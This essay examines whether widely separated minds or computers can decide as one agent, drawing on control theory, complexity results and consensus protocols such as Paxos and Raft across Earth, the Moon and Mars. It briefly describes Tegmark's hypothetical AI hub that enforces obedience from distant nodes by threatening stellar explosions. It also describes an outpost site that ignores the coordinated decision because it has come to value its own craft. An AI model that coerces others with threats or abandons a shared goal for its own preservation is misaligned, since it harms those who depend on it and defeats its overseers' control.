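Cannell says that light travels 300 centimetres in one subjective second for a mind sped up a billion times. The correct figure is 30 centimetres, which strengthens his argument. He concludes that the core of such a mind would have to fit into a desktop computer, though it could keep a larger store of knowledge farther away. He also thinks that a strong singleton, global governments and modern markets would be unlikely or impossible at such speeds. "Singleton" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making body with no rival in the world.

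In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Henson similarly holds that a mind cannot be "of one mind" if much of it is unaware of the current situation. Even a community of separate minds would have to be physically small for its members to talk as people do on the telephone. Allowing two subjective seconds for a reply, he finds that a community running a million times faster than people could be at most 300 metres across.

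All this makes it very likely that distant groups of fast minds would come to know and think different things. It is weaker evidence that they could have no common decision-maker. Cannell compares the delays at million-fold speed with those of the Roman Empire and of America before its Civil War, and both had a central government. An emperor could set a province's taxes without knowing current opinion there. At billion-fold speed, a message would take more than six subjective years to cross the world, so a government would have far less current information. But a decision can still bind people who hear of it late, if they are willing to carry it out. One commenter on the essay similarly objected that calling strong singletons impossible assumes a great deal about how much they rely on communication.

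### Running more slowly

Other commenters replied to Cannell that an electronic mind doesn't have to run as fast as it can. If it needs an answer from the other side of the world, it can slow down until the wait seems short, or just wait. The planet-sized computer could do its most general thinking at 25 cycles a second and stay synchronised.

This is a good reply for a system that already has one set of aims, because it can slow all its parts together. Rivals may not be able to slow down together. Sandberg describes contests in which nearly all the gain goes to the fastest, so it can be rational to buy more speed than is efficient. In share trading, estimates of the value of a one-millisecond advantage range from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. Competing minds could therefore stay fast and separate even if each would prefer that they all slow down.

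Slowing down also makes a larger machine possible, because a slower machine gives off less heat. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, cutting the speed to about 3 per cent reduces the heat from each cubic metre to a thousandth. This raises the largest radius the computer can have without overheating from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. The units that can stay in step grow only about 32-fold in width, so the larger machine contains some 32,000 times as many of them. Slower thinking therefore makes a machine of fixed size more unified, but a machine enlarged as far as the reduced heat allows is less unified than the original.

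### Layers that hold and layers that come apart

The other reply is that the layers let the machine work as a single system. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* proposes subsystems that are each synchronised internally and exchange messages on a slower timescale to form a unified whole. The universe might then seem to move at a convenient speed to the whole but appear frozen to its individual members.

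But the 2018 paper also explains how this can fail. Sandberg describes an empire that loses a province because the rebels can dig in before troops arrive from the capital. Empires reduce this risk by giving power to local governors, who can respond at once. He also warns that if work speeds up locally but messages do not, subsystems may benefit from breaking away. Human institutions also have layers, from constitutions that change slowly to fashions that change fast. He thinks that meaningful control ends when the layers lose touch with one another, and that this may have contributed to the financial crisis, as regulators did not understand traders' new instruments.

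How well the layers hold together depends largely on what the lower ones are. The module that halts when it gets hot has no goals for the climate simulation, and it could run for a billion cycles without developing any. Cannell's fast minds are complete minds, and one running at billion-fold speed would have two and a half subjective years to reconsider its goals during a signal's round trip across the planet. If the lower layers are like the module, a slow top layer can regulate a very large system, and the result may well be one agent. If they are like Cannell's minds, the top layer has to win their cooperation or force it, and the result is closer to a federation or an empire.

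Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, imagines the second kind on a cosmic scale. A central AI, the hub, deals with nodes that may be as large as solar systems or galaxies. The hub could give the nodes technology, defence and backup copies of their minds in return for work on calculations so long that it was worth waiting thousands or millions of years for the results. The hub could also use threats. Tegmark points out that Rome could not send troops to a distant province quickly, so it relied partly on local soldiers and officials who could punish people almost immediately. His hub similarly posts a guard near each node, a simple AI that checks whether the node has paid its taxes. If the node has not paid, the guard drops matter onto a nearby white dwarf, a dense dead star that the hub has brought close to its maximum stable mass, and the explosion destroys the region.

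Tegmark makes the guard stupid on purpose because a simple machine is easier to keep loyal. It only carries out the hub's standing order, so it decides nothing about the punishment. The hub can't decide much at the time either, because a message forgiving a late payment might arrive long after the explosion. Tegmark leaves open whether cooperation over such distances would rest on mutual benefit or on threats. In both cases the nodes would have their own aims, so the whole would not be an integrated agent.

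### Does the top level decide or only ratify?

Sandberg complicates his own proposal when he writes that the conscious mind consistently seems to credit itself with behaviour and perceptions that lower levels produced several hundred milliseconds before they became conscious. It also experiences itself as unitary, even in people whose brains have lost the main connection between the two halves. He expects the top level of a much larger mind to be similar and to experience itself as acting in real time despite its slowness. If so, a top level's report that it is in charge of a unified mind is rather weak evidence that it is in charge or that the mind is unified.

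He cites two papers by the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet, from 1979 and 1985. In the experiments behind the later paper, people moved a hand whenever they liked and used a fast clock to report when they had first felt the urge. Electrical activity in the brain began to build up about half a second before the movement, but the reported urge came only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain starts such acts unconsciously, but he thought consciousness could still veto them in the time left.

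Researchers have since disputed what the build-up means. Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene argued in 2012 that much of it may come from averaging. Brain activity fluctuates at random, and people with no reason to move at a particular moment may tend to move when it happens to be high. Averaging many trials aligned to the moment of movement then makes the fluctuations look like preparation. If so, the decision could come much closer to the reported urge. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues reported that the build-up preceded arbitrary choices but was largely absent when people chose which charity should receive real money. Critics also doubt that anyone can time an urge so precisely by watching a clock. Libet's experiments therefore don't establish that people are wrong to think they decide consciously. The evidence is weakest for deliberate choices, which one would expect a top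 level to handle.

In a planet-sized computer the lag comes from the speed of light, so the question does not depend on Libet's experiments. The top level ratifies a choice only if it can refuse it in time to change the outcome. It played a different part in each of the three choices about the burst pipe.

The modules had halted before any message could have left the region, so the top level could not have refused the halt. But it had set the temperature limit, and the modules would have kept running if the limit had been higher. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the policy that adapts here is the top level's. So the top level decided, a year in advance, that modules this hot would halt, and it would be largely right to take the credit.

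It would be largely wrong to say that the top level decided where to reroute the work. The region compared the options and chose the new modules, and it would have chosen different ones if those had been idle. The top level was notified within 0.04 seconds and could have reversed the choice, but that would have meant moving everything twice. If it let the choice stand, it ratified the region's decision. Postponing the climate simulation was the only choice that the top level made at the time and with the relevant facts available. A record kept at the top might still list all three decisions as the top level's own.

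Where people form the top level, they can end up merely ratifying decisions made below them, even when they have time to refuse. Sandberg notes that faster drones make the human pilot the slowest part of the system, while acting responsibly still takes time. The pilot gets the blame for both poor performance and morally questionable actions. Stopping to consider each target reduces the drone's performance, but if the pilot approves whatever the software proposes, the software makes the choice and the pilot keeps only formal authority.

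## Two sites that share information late

In the planet-sized computer, a top level set limits for the levels below it. Two sites can also work as one system when neither is above the other, as long as they pursue the same goal. John Wentworth explains how in *Distributed Decisions*, an essay on LessWrong.

Wentworth imagines arranging to watch a film with friends. He looks for it on Netflix while a friend searches a pile of DVDs. The friend doesn't find it, hasn't heard from Wentworth, and so looks on Netflix too. One person who looked on Netflix twice would have forgotten the first search, but two people who are slow to reach each other may find the film sooner by searching separately, even if they sometimes repeat each other's work.

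He calls such a group a distributed Bayesian agent. "Bayesian" means that it assigns probabilities to what it doesn't know and bases them on evidence. Each action maximises the expected value of the shared goal, given the information available to whoever takes it. If *u* is the value of the outcome and a site has observed *y*, the site takes the action *a* that maximises

$$\sum_{w} P(w \mid y)\, u(w, a)$$

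where *w* runs over the possible states of the world. The group wants the highest expected value over all of these. But a site that has observed *y* can't affect the worlds in which it would have observed something else, so it loses nothing by leaving them out. Its probabilities also have to cover what the other sites may know and how they will act.

A system can therefore pursue one goal without gathering its knowledge in one place, and most of that knowledge can stay where it is. In Wentworth's example of a company, a cashier in New York doesn't need to know how an assembly line station in Shenzhen works. If the station's costs rise by ten cents an item, the cashier only needs a new price.

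One commenter fairly objected that the friends could have drawn up a list of places to search and divided it between them. Wentworth's condition tests each action against what the others are expected to do, so it doesn't distinguish a good division of the work from a poor one.

### One repair and two launch pads

Suppose a relay satellite fails, and the hub on Earth and the outpost on Mars each have a repair craft ready. Each site has clear weather with probability 0.8, independently of the other, and can launch only in clear weather. Each must decide whether to launch before it can hear from the other. If one craft goes, it repairs the satellite, for a payoff of 10. If both go, they collide on arrival, for a payoff of -10. If neither goes, the payoff is 0.

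| Joint policy | Chance of one launch | Chance of two | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither launches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the hub launches if clear | 0.8 | 0 | 8 |
| Only the outpost launches if clear | 0.8 | 0 | 8 |
| Both launch if clear | 0.32 | 0.64 | −3.2 |
| Instant communication | 0.96 | 0 | 9.6 |

So the sites should agree beforehand that only one of them will launch. They lose an average of 1.6 because of the delay, since 16 per cent of the time the chosen site is cloudy while the idle one is clear.

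A single bit from the hub, meaning "clear" or "not clear", would recover the whole 1.6. The outpost wouldn't have to ask for it. If its launch window stayed open for one crossing time, the outpost could wait to hear whether the hub had launched, and launch only if the hub had not. Asking for approval would take at least twice as long.

Having only the hub launch and having only the outpost launch are equally good, so the sites also need a tie-break fixed in advance. Nearly any rule would work, such as the alphabetical order of the planets. If each site chose the policy in which it launches itself, they would end up with −3.2. If each left the launch to the other, the satellite would stay broken. Two sites running identical programs without a tie-break could launch at random, but their best random policy, in which each launches 5 times in 12 when clear, is worth only 3.3.

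Now suppose the weather on Mars is worse and the outpost is clear only half the time. Having only the outpost launch is then worth 5, while having only the hub launch is still worth 8. But if the sites have settled on the outpost, neither can improve the result alone. When the hub is clear, launching there as well would lower the expected value from 5 to 0, and if the outpost didn't launch, neither site would. Each site is doing the best it can given what the other does, as Wentworth's condition requires, yet the expected value is 3 lower than if only the hub launched.

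Control theorists call such a pair of policies person-by-person optimal. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, point out that such a pair can be arbitrarily worse than the best joint policy. To find the best one, somebody has to compare whole joint policies.

Mahajan and Mannan study a similar problem in which two devices share a radio channel. Each device can hold one packet of data and can detect only whether it holds one itself. If both transmit at once, neither packet gets through. For each device, the plan either lets it transmit or doesn't, so there are again four options. In most situations the best plan gives the turn to the device that is more likely to have a packet, or to either one if they are equally likely. When the penalty for transmitting is small and both devices are probably empty, it is best to let both try. Letting both try can also be best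 in the repair mission. If each site were clear only a fifth of the time, "both launch if clear" would be worth 2.8 and a single launcher only 2.

### Witsenhausen's claim about old news

The repair mission happens only once, but in a system that runs for years, each site keeps receiving delayed reports of what the other observed and did, and has to decide how to use them.

In 1971 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen proposed a model of this, called delayed sharing. At each time step, every site makes an observation, acts, and learns what the other sites observed and did *n* steps earlier. What a site knows at time *t* has two parts. The common information, Δ<sub>t</sub>, is all sites' observations and actions up to time *t* − *n*, which every site knows by time *t*. The private information, Λ<sub>t</sub>, is what the site itself has observed and done since then.

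The common information grows at every step, and the number of possible policies grows much faster. A single controller has an easy way out. It can replace its whole history with a list of probabilities for the present state of the world, and it loses nothing by forgetting the rest. Witsenhausen claimed, without a proof, that several sites could do something similar. On his account they could replace all the common information with

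$$P(X_{t-n} \mid \Delta_t)$$

which is the probability of each state the world might have been in *n* steps ago. Each site would then choose an action from these probabilities and its private information.

Pravin Varaiya and Jean Walrand showed in 1978 that the claim is true for a delay of one step but false for longer delays. With a delay of one step, the outpost lacks only the hub's latest observation, whose probabilities follow from the state of the world. With a delay of two steps, the outpost also lacks the hub's last action. Estimating that action requires the hub's policy, which Witsenhausen's summary leaves out.

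Their counterexample, which Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2011), in *Optimal Control Strategies in Delayed Sharing Information Structures*, also solve, can be told as a story about fuel. The hub and the outpost supply the same depot. The depot needs *x* + *y* tonnes more than usual, where *x* and *y* vary around zero with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. The outpost knows only *y* when it sends *u* extra tonnes. By the time the hub sends *v* extra tonnes, it has learned both *x* and *y*, but the news of *u* is still on its way. The cost is

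$$(x + y - u - v)^2 + v^2$$

so the sites want to meet the need without making the hub send much. The outpost's best choice is *u* = 1.5*y*, its best guess at the total. The hub knows this policy and knows *y*, so it can calculate *u* before any message about it arrives, and then send half of what is still missing. The average cost is 0.375.

Witsenhausen's summary would give the hub only the depot's state from two steps earlier, which is the total *x* + *y*. The hub can't work out *y* from the total, so it can't work out *u* either. The lowest average cost the two sites can then achieve is 0.6.

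Kurtaran proposed a different summary in 1979. Nayyar and colleagues believe that his proof is incomplete, though they could neither repair it nor find a counterexample. The question stayed open until they published their own solution. Mahajan (2011) calls it a 40-year-old problem in the slides for a talk, *Separation result for delayed sharing information structures*.

### A coordinator who sees only common information

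Nayyar and colleagues imagine a coordinator who knows the common information and nothing else. The coordinator can't tell a site what to do, because the right action may depend on something only that site has seen. What it can do is give each site a rule that assigns an action to every possible piece of private information. In the repair mission, "launch if clear" and "stay down whatever the weather" are such rules. Writing γ<sup>1</sup> and γ<sup>2</sup> for the two rules and ψ for the coordinator's way of choosing them, we have

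$$(\gamma^1_t, \gamma^2_t) = \psi_t(\Delta_t, \text{all earlier rules}), \qquad u^k_t = \gamma^k_t(\Lambda^k_t)$$

The sites only look up their actions, so the coordinator is the single decision-maker, and theorists have known for decades how to solve problems of that kind. Nayyar and colleagues prove that nothing is lost by this change, because for any policies the two sites could have followed, some coordinator would produce exactly the same actions, and any coordinator's actions could likewise be produced by some pair of site policies.

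The coordinator doesn't have to keep the whole history either. It needs only the joint probabilities of the present state of the world and each site's private information. Alternatively, it can keep Witsenhausen's probabilities for the state *n* steps ago, along with the rules the sites have followed since. In the fuel example, the added rule lets the hub calculate *u*.

Suppose the repair mission comes up every week and the weather tends to persist. A site that was clear last week is clear this week with probability 0.9, and a site that was cloudy is clear with probability 0.4. In the long run, each site is still clear 80 per cent of the time. News of this week's weather on Mars will reach Earth too late, but both sites have last week's weather data for both places. The coordinator's best rules are then as follows.

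| Last week's weather | How often | Who launches if clear | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clear | 0.64 | Hub, by the tie-break | 9 |
| Only the hub clear | 0.16 | Hub | 9 |
| Only the outpost clear | 0.16 | Outpost | 9 |
| Both under cloud | 0.04 | Hub, by the tie-break | 4 |

With week-old news, the average is 8.8, halfway between the 8 the sites could get with no news and the 9.6 they would get with instant communication.

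The coordinator also deals with a problem that had held up earlier attempts, which is that what an action reveals depends on the policy behind it. Suppose the outpost learns that the hub did not launch. If the hub's rule was to launch when clear, Earth must have been cloudy, but if its rule was never to launch, the outpost has learned nothing about the weather. Mahajan describes the problem as how one controller can know how another will interpret its actions. With a coordinator, both sites know both rules, so they interpret each action the same way.

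The method can also save a lot of work. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gives a small example in which two controllers each see one shared bit and one private bit, then choose between two actions. Each controller has 16 possible policies, which makes 256 pairs to compare. A coordinator can treat the two values of the shared bit separately. For each value, each controller has 4 possible rules, which makes 16 pairs, so the coordinator compares only 32 pairs in total.

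### Where the coordinator is

The coordinator need not exist, because it uses only what every site knows, so every site can do its calculations. Mahajan and Mannan call it fictitious, a way of explaining the method. On the first day, both sites have the same common information and work out the same pair of rules. Each site remembers the pair and applies its own rule. When the next batch of old reports becomes known to both sites, they again have the same inputs and work out the same pair as each other.

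If only Mars had clear skies the week before, the hub therefore keeps its craft on the ground, even if the sky over Earth is now clear. It does so without instructions from Mars, because each site works out independently, at about the same time, that it is the outpost's turn. The decision about whose turn it is is binding, since neither site will contradict it, but neither has authority over the other. Both sites make the decision in full, so it would be wrong to look for a single place where the system makes it.

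The Mars outpost alone decides whether the craft actually leaves, based on the weather there. The two sites therefore share only part of the decision.

Kenton and colleagues' algorithm would count the two sites as one agent, because both adapt to pursue the same payoff. That seems right here, since any disagreement about the facts ends *n* steps later, when both sites have the private information that caused it. Such a pair is close to an integrated agent whose records are always slightly out of date.

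However, much of the deciding happened before the system started running. Mahajan and Mannan stress that someone chooses every site's strategy at that stage. The tie-break, the probabilities and the value of a repair all come from it, as would any policy that copies of one program agreed on before they separated.

### When the sites' models or records differ

This depends on both sites calculating from the same model. Suppose the rule is that the site more likely to be clear launches. If the hub puts its own chance of being clear at 0.8 and the outpost's at 0.7, while the outpost reverses the two numbers, each site will launch whenever it is clear. Both will have followed the rule, but they will still lose 3.2 on average. An error that both sites share would do much less harm. If both wrongly thought the hub was more likely to be clear, the hub would launch alone, and the system would lose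 only the difference between the two sites' chances.

The two sites must also share a goal. If the outpost had come to value saving its own craft over repairing the satellite, it could do the coordinator's calculation perfectly and then ignore the result. The hub would find out one light delay later at the earliest. Sites with different goals would need some other way to decide, such as a vote.

The common information has to be exactly the same at every site. The proofs assume a fixed delay and a channel that loses nothing. *Optimal Two Player LQR State Feedback With Varying Delay* (2014) points out that real networks have noise, limited data rates and lost packets, so the delay varies. Designers can fix the delay by treating every message as if it took the longest possible time, but then the sites ignore information they already have. On the link with Mars, a message that arrived in 3 minutes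 would go unused until 22 minutes had passed. If the designers also allowed for the weeks when the Sun disturbs the signal, the sites would be working with information that was weeks old.

Lost messages are worse than late ones. If the outpost's weather report may have gone missing, the outpost can't treat it as common until the hub confirms it. But the confirmation may go missing too, so the hub can't be sure that the outpost knows the report arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem and have proved that no number of confirmations removes the doubt completely. In practice the sites would have to accept a small chance of acting on different records, and choose rules under which a mismatch does little damage. For the repair mission, the outpost could stay down unless it is sure that it has the turn and that the hub knows this.

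### The cost of finding the best policies

Even with one goal and perfect records, the best joint policy may be infeasible to compute. Suppose each site makes a yes-or-no observation at each of ten steps and then picks one of two actions. Each site has 2,046 possible observation histories across the ten steps, and a policy assigns an action to each history. Each site therefore has 2<sup>2046</sup> possible policies, a number with 616 digits.

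Cleverer methods avoid trying every joint policy, but Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, proved a limit on how much these methods can help. When two or more agents share a reward but each sees only its own observations, finding the best joint policy for a fixed number of steps is complete for the complexity class NEXP. This means no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the worst case the time most likely grows doubly exponentially, as the number of policies does. For a single agent that can't see the whole state of the world, exact algorithms need only exponential time.

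Their proof shows where the difficulty comes from by turning a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to cover a large square grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. In the task, each agent learns one position on the grid, one bit at a time, and then names a tile for it without knowing the other's position. The agents avoid a penalty only if their answers could belong to one correct tiling. To be sure of avoiding it whatever the positions are, they need a complete tiling in advance. With a grid about a million squares wide, the task takes some 80 steps, but the agents have to prepare for about a trillion squares. If they could compare positions before answering, they would only need two tiles that fit.

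The coordinator doesn't remove this difficulty because, as Mahajan and Mannan note, it has to choose among rules, which far outnumber actions. The number of rules grows with the delay because each site builds up more private information. The following numbers are for yes-or-no observations and two actions.

| Delay in steps | Possible private observations | Rules for each site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
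| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 13 | 8,192 | about 10<sup>2466</sup> |

When a step lasts a tenth of a second, the delay between the Earth and the Moon is thirteen steps. So the delay ratio limits joint planning much as it limits the size of a mind. If the hub and the outpost on Mars revise their plans once a day, yesterday's reports have always arrived, so the delay counts as one step and there are few rules to compare. Witsenhausen's simple summary is also correct in that case. If they tried to coordinate every tenth of a second, no computer could search all the rules.

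Bernstein and colleagues' results concern the worst case, and many real problems are easier. A person can solve the repair mission on paper. For harder problems, designers can improve one site's policy while holding the other's fixed, then swap, and repeat until neither changes. This takes much less computation, but it may stop at a pair of policies like the one worth 5 in the repair mission, when a pair worth 8 exists.

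### Learning when news is late

So far we have assumed that the sites know the odds. If they have to learn them, a site that acts on what it alone has learned can damage the plan. Suppose the outpost notices that its weather is much better than anyone expected and decides that it should have the turn. It may well be right, but the hub hasn't seen those measurements yet and will launch too. The outpost has to wait until its measurements are common information, so that both sites can change their policies at the same step. The slowest link therefore limits how fast the sites can learn a joint policy, though each site can still learn freely about matters that the other's plans don't depend on, such as how to handle its own drill.

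In 2020 Baiming Chen and colleagues trained groups of simulated agents whose actions took effect late. Each agent's input included the actions it had already chosen but not yet carried out. During training, the part of the program that evaluated the agents' choices received all the agents' observations. Afterwards, each agent acted on its own information. This method suits a system that its designers can train in one place and then send out, but it is less useful for sites that have to learn after they have separated.

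In 2019, Jakob Foerster and colleagues used a version of the coordinator in a program for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The program tracks what all the players know and picks rules that turn each player's private view into a move. With two players, it scored higher than any previously published program. But the players trained together, so they started with the same model, and a shared model would be hard to maintain across sites that learn far apart.

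Xiangyu Liu and Kaiqing Zhang showed in 2023 that agents can learn good policies in a time that grows only slightly faster than a polynomial if they share enough of their information, for instance with a delay of one step, and if each agent's observations reveal enough about the state of the world. Policies are good in this sense if no agent could gain much by changing its own policy alone. When the agents share a goal, this standard is close to the person-by-person standard, and a hub that always left the repair to a cloudier Mars would meet it.

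## Binding votes among computers on Earth, the Moon and Mars

Two sites that work out the same plan from the same records don't need to vote. But if their records or aims may differ, they need a procedure that produces one answer and keeps it. Database engineers have solved much of this problem because they store copies of the same data on several computers, any of which may crash.

Suppose a depot in Earth orbit holds one spare reactor. The Moon and Mars outposts both request it, and the depot will send it wherever the system decides. The simplest procedure is to have a single computer accept the first request it receives. Lamport (2001), in *Paxos Made Simple*, rejects this because one crash would stop all further decisions. Instead, several computers vote, and a proposal is chosen once a majority has accepted it.

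Lamport's protocol is called Paxos. He had presented it earlier, in *The Part-Time Parliament* (1998), as the procedure of a parliament on a Greek island, where legislators kept leaving the chamber and messengers were forgetful. Ongaro and Ousterhout designed Raft to do the same job but be easier to learn (*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, 2014). Howard and Mortier rewrote Paxos in Raft's vocabulary and found that the two differ only in how they elect a leader (*Paxos vs Raft*, 2020). The steps below describe Raft.

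### From proposal to commitment

Three voters run on Earth, one on the Moon and one on Mars. Each keeps a log, which is a numbered list of decisions, and carries out the entries in order. Raft divides time into numbered terms, and each term has at most one leader.

The leader of term 6 crashes after entry 40. After too long without a message from the leader, a voter on Earth moves to term 7, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Each voter can vote only once per term. The candidate needs three of the five votes to become leader. It can get the remaining two from the other voters on Earth, so it doesn't have to wait for Mars.

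The new leader receives both outposts' requests for the reactor and picks the one from Mars. It writes "reactor to Mars" in its log as entry 41, marks the entry with term 7 and sends it to the other four voters. Each voter checks that the message does not come from an outdated term and that its log matches the leader's up to entry 40. If both checks pass, the voter stores the entry and acknowledges it.

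Entry 41 is committed once three voters, including the leader, have stored it. The leader can then instruct the depot to send the reactor. It also notifies the other voters that the entry is committed, and this message reaches Mars 3 to 22 minutes later.

### Why a later vote cannot contradict it

Any two majorities of five voters share at least one voter, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. So two candidates can't both win the same term unless somebody votes twice. The same is true for any number of voters *n*, because a majority has at least (*n* + 1)/2 members, so two majorities together have at least *n* + 1.

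The overlap also protects decisions from later leaders. Suppose the leader crashes just after committing entry 41. The Moon's voter has not received the entry yet, and it stands for election in term 8 to try to assign the reactor to the Moon. It needs three votes, and at least one must come from a voter that has stored entry 41. In Raft, that voter rejects the candidate because the candidate's log is less up to date than its own. In Paxos, the voter supports the candidate but sends entry 41 with its vote, and the new leader has to propose that entry again. Either way, entry 41 still gives the reactor to Mars. A later entry could redirect it to the Moon, but every log would then contain both decisions in the same order.

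The crashed leader may have sent a different proposal that is still on its way. Term numbers keep it from causing trouble, because a voter that has joined term 8 rejects anything marked term 7. Lamport notes that Paxos stays correct even if messages arrive long after their sender gave up on the proposal, which is useful when messages can take 22 minutes. Even if a new Raft leader finds an entry from an earlier term on a majority of voters, it can't treat that entry as committed until it has also put an entry from its own term on a majority.

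A decision can become binding before any site can confirm it. Suppose the leader is on Mars, at its greatest distance from Earth, and sends out an entry at noon. Two voters on Earth store it at about 12:22. The leader's own copy makes three, so no later leader can replace the entry. But Raft voters report only to the leader, which doesn't receive their reports until almost 12:45. In Paxos, voters may also report to one another. The voters on Earth could then confirm within a fraction of a second that the decision was binding, some 22 minutes before the leader could.

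### Three ways to place five votes

An elected leader needs two acknowledgements besides its own vote, so a decision takes one round trip to the second nearest of the other voters. The times in the table are based on a delay of 0.05 seconds each way between voters on the same world, and they exclude computing time.

| Votes on Earth, Moon, Mars | Leader on Earth | Leader on Moon | Leader on Mars | Can decide alone |
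|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.1 s | 2.6 s | 6.2 to 44.6 min | Earth |
| 2, 1, 2 | 2.6 s | 2.6 s | 6.2 to 44.6 min | No world |
| 1, 1, 3 | 6.2 to 44.6 min | 6.2 to 44.6 min | 0.1 s | Mars |

With three votes on Earth, Mars waits at least 6.2 minutes for any decision, wherever the leader is. If the leader is on Earth, the request has to travel there and the answer back. If the leader is on Mars, it has to collect votes from Earth or the Moon. When the Sun blocks the signal, Earth can still commit decisions as before, but Mars can't commit any, even about its own wells.

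In the second placement, Earth and the Moon can reach a decision in 2.6 seconds. If the Moon's voter fails, Earth and Mars need each other's votes, and every decision takes at least 6.2 minutes. If the Moon's voter fails while Mars is out of contact, the system can't make any decisions.

The third placement reverses the first, so computers on Mars can make a binding decision in a tenth of a second, and the result reaches Earth later. A hub on Earth might still have far more computing power and all the engineers, but it could not bind the system without a vote from Mars. Where the votes are placed therefore determines where the system can make binding decisions quickly. A better protocol can't change this while a distant vote is required.

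Designers can have different groups of voters decide different matters. A group with most of its voters on Mars could keep the log of decisions about wells, while a group with most of its voters on Earth keeps the log for launches. Each planet then decides quickly on its own matters. A decision that affects both logs, such as launching a drill for a particular well, still needs both groups.

They can also require different numbers of votes for elections and for commitments. Heidi Howard, Dahlia Malkhi and Alexander Spiegelman showed in 2016 that only these two kinds of majority need to overlap, so with *n* voters it is enough that

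$$q_1 + q_2 > n$$

where *q*<sub>1</sub> is the number of votes needed to elect a leader and *q*<sub>2</sub> the number needed to commit an entry. With five voters, the system could elect leaders with four votes and commit entries with two. In the second placement, a leader on either Earth or Mars could then commit entries in 0.1 seconds with the other voter on its own planet. The disadvantage is that four votes always include at least one from each planet. If the leader crashed while the Sun was in the way, the system would have no leader until contact resumed.

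### Moving the votes to Mars

As the Mars outpost grows, it may make sense to move the system from the first placement to the third. Letting each voter switch to the new voter list when it receives notice of the change would be dangerous, because Earth's three voters could commit one decision under the old list while Mars's three committed another under the new one. These two majorities have no voter in common.

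Ongaro and Ousterhout solve this with a transitional stage, in which every decision needs a majority of the old voters and a majority of the new ones. Here, the old majority must include a voter on Earth and the new one a voter on Mars, so neither planet can make the change without the other. With a leader on Earth, the transitional arrangement takes one round trip to commit and the final arrangement takes another, or 12 to 89 minutes in total. The new voters on Mars would receive copies of the log before they could vote.

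### Simulated votes and interplanetary money

In *Legible Consensus*, Mason (2026) simulated Paxos on ten computers, with five on Earth, one in low Earth orbit, one on the Moon and three on Mars. Committing anything required all five computers on Earth. To start a proposal, a computer also had to reach at least one computer at its own location and one at every location closer to Earth. While Mars was cut off for 15 minutes, all proposals from Mars failed and all others succeeded.

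Decisions took 0.183 seconds when proposed from Earth, 0.131 from orbit and 5.1 from the Moon. Those proposed from the satellite were faster than those from Earth because the satellite was closer to the ground stations than they were to one another. The Moon's time is about twice the 2.6 seconds in the table above because Mason's proposals went through both rounds of Paxos, while an established leader needs only the second.

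For comparison, Mason tested a rule that requires a vote from every level, and it failed throughout the blackout. This is a weak comparison because an ordinary majority vote could also have continued. The levels still in contact had seven of the ten computers, and a majority needs only six. The simulation is therefore better evidence about where to put the votes than about the advantages of a special voting rule.

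Under the strictest rule, a single simulated crash on Earth stopped all commitments, and a satellite that could reach only three of Earth's five stations never succeeded. When Mason required only three of the five votes, 98 per cent of proposals during the blackout succeeded even after two crashes. Mars failed even before the blackout, because two rounds take at least 12.4 minutes and the simulator timed out sooner. The simulation left out orbital motion, antenna schedules and computers that send false messages, so it tests the design rather than a working link.

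Mason calls a decision global even if only Earth's computers took part in it, because any later proposer will discover it and cannot contradict it. This is close to what a binding decision means here. Mars can be bound by a decision without voting on it or even knowing about it.

Bitcoin, a digital currency, uses a different method to keep one shared record. Computers called miners compete to add blocks of payments, and the network adds one about every ten minutes. *Bitcoin as an Interplanetary Monetary Standard with Proof-of-Transit Timestamping* (2025) concludes that synchronised mining between Earth and Mars is impractical, although computers on Mars could check the record, make local payments and settle accounts with Earth later. At the greatest distance, miners on Earth would typically have added two blocks by the time miners on Mars received the first. If most of the computing power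 stayed on Earth, miners on Mars would nearly always be extending an outdated record. Their position would be much like that of a single voter on Mars when Earth has three.

### What the impossibility results rule out

In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no protocol can guarantee a decision if even one computer may stop without warning. Their theorem assumes that messages always arrive but may take any length of time, and that the computers have no synchronised clocks, make no random choices and can't tell whether another computer has stopped or is just slow.

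The proof first shows that some starting position leaves both outcomes open. If none did, one could line up the starting positions so that each differs from the next in only one computer's input, and somewhere in the line two neighboring positions would lead to different outcomes. But if the computer whose input differs sent no messages, the others would reach the same outcome from both positions, which is a contradiction. The proof then shows that from any open position, one can delay and reorder the messages so that every message eventually arrives and the outcome remains open. Repeating this gives a run that never ends in a decision.

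Because of the theorem, Paxos and Raft can't guarantee that a vote will finish, though they never produce contradictory decisions as long as voters follow the rules. Lamport gives the example of two proposers that keep interrupting each other with higher-numbered proposals. If most of the voters were on Earth, a proposer on Mars would usually lose such a contest. After the voters on Earth promise to consider its proposal, they wait a full round trip of 6 to 45 minutes for the proposal itself to arrive, and a rival on Earth can interrupt with a higher-numbered proposal at any point during that time.

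Fischer and colleagues also wrote that their result does not make such problems unsolvable in practice. Real systems have clocks and can choose at random. In Ongaro and Ousterhout's tests on five servers, elections without randomness took more than 10 seconds because candidates repeatedly split the vote. Adding up to 5 milliseconds of random waiting cut the typical interruption to 287 milliseconds. The travel time of light between planets is known, so a site can work out when a reply is overdue. But if no reply comes, it can't tell whether the other site or the link has failed.

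Ongaro and Ousterhout recommend that voters try to replace a silent leader only after waiting about ten times as long as the leader needs to contact everyone and hear back. With Mars at its farthest, that wait would be more than seven hours, and if the leader crashed, the system could decide nothing for about that long. A system with three votes on Earth can avoid this by letting only Earth's voters stand for election and basing their waiting time on the delays on Earth.

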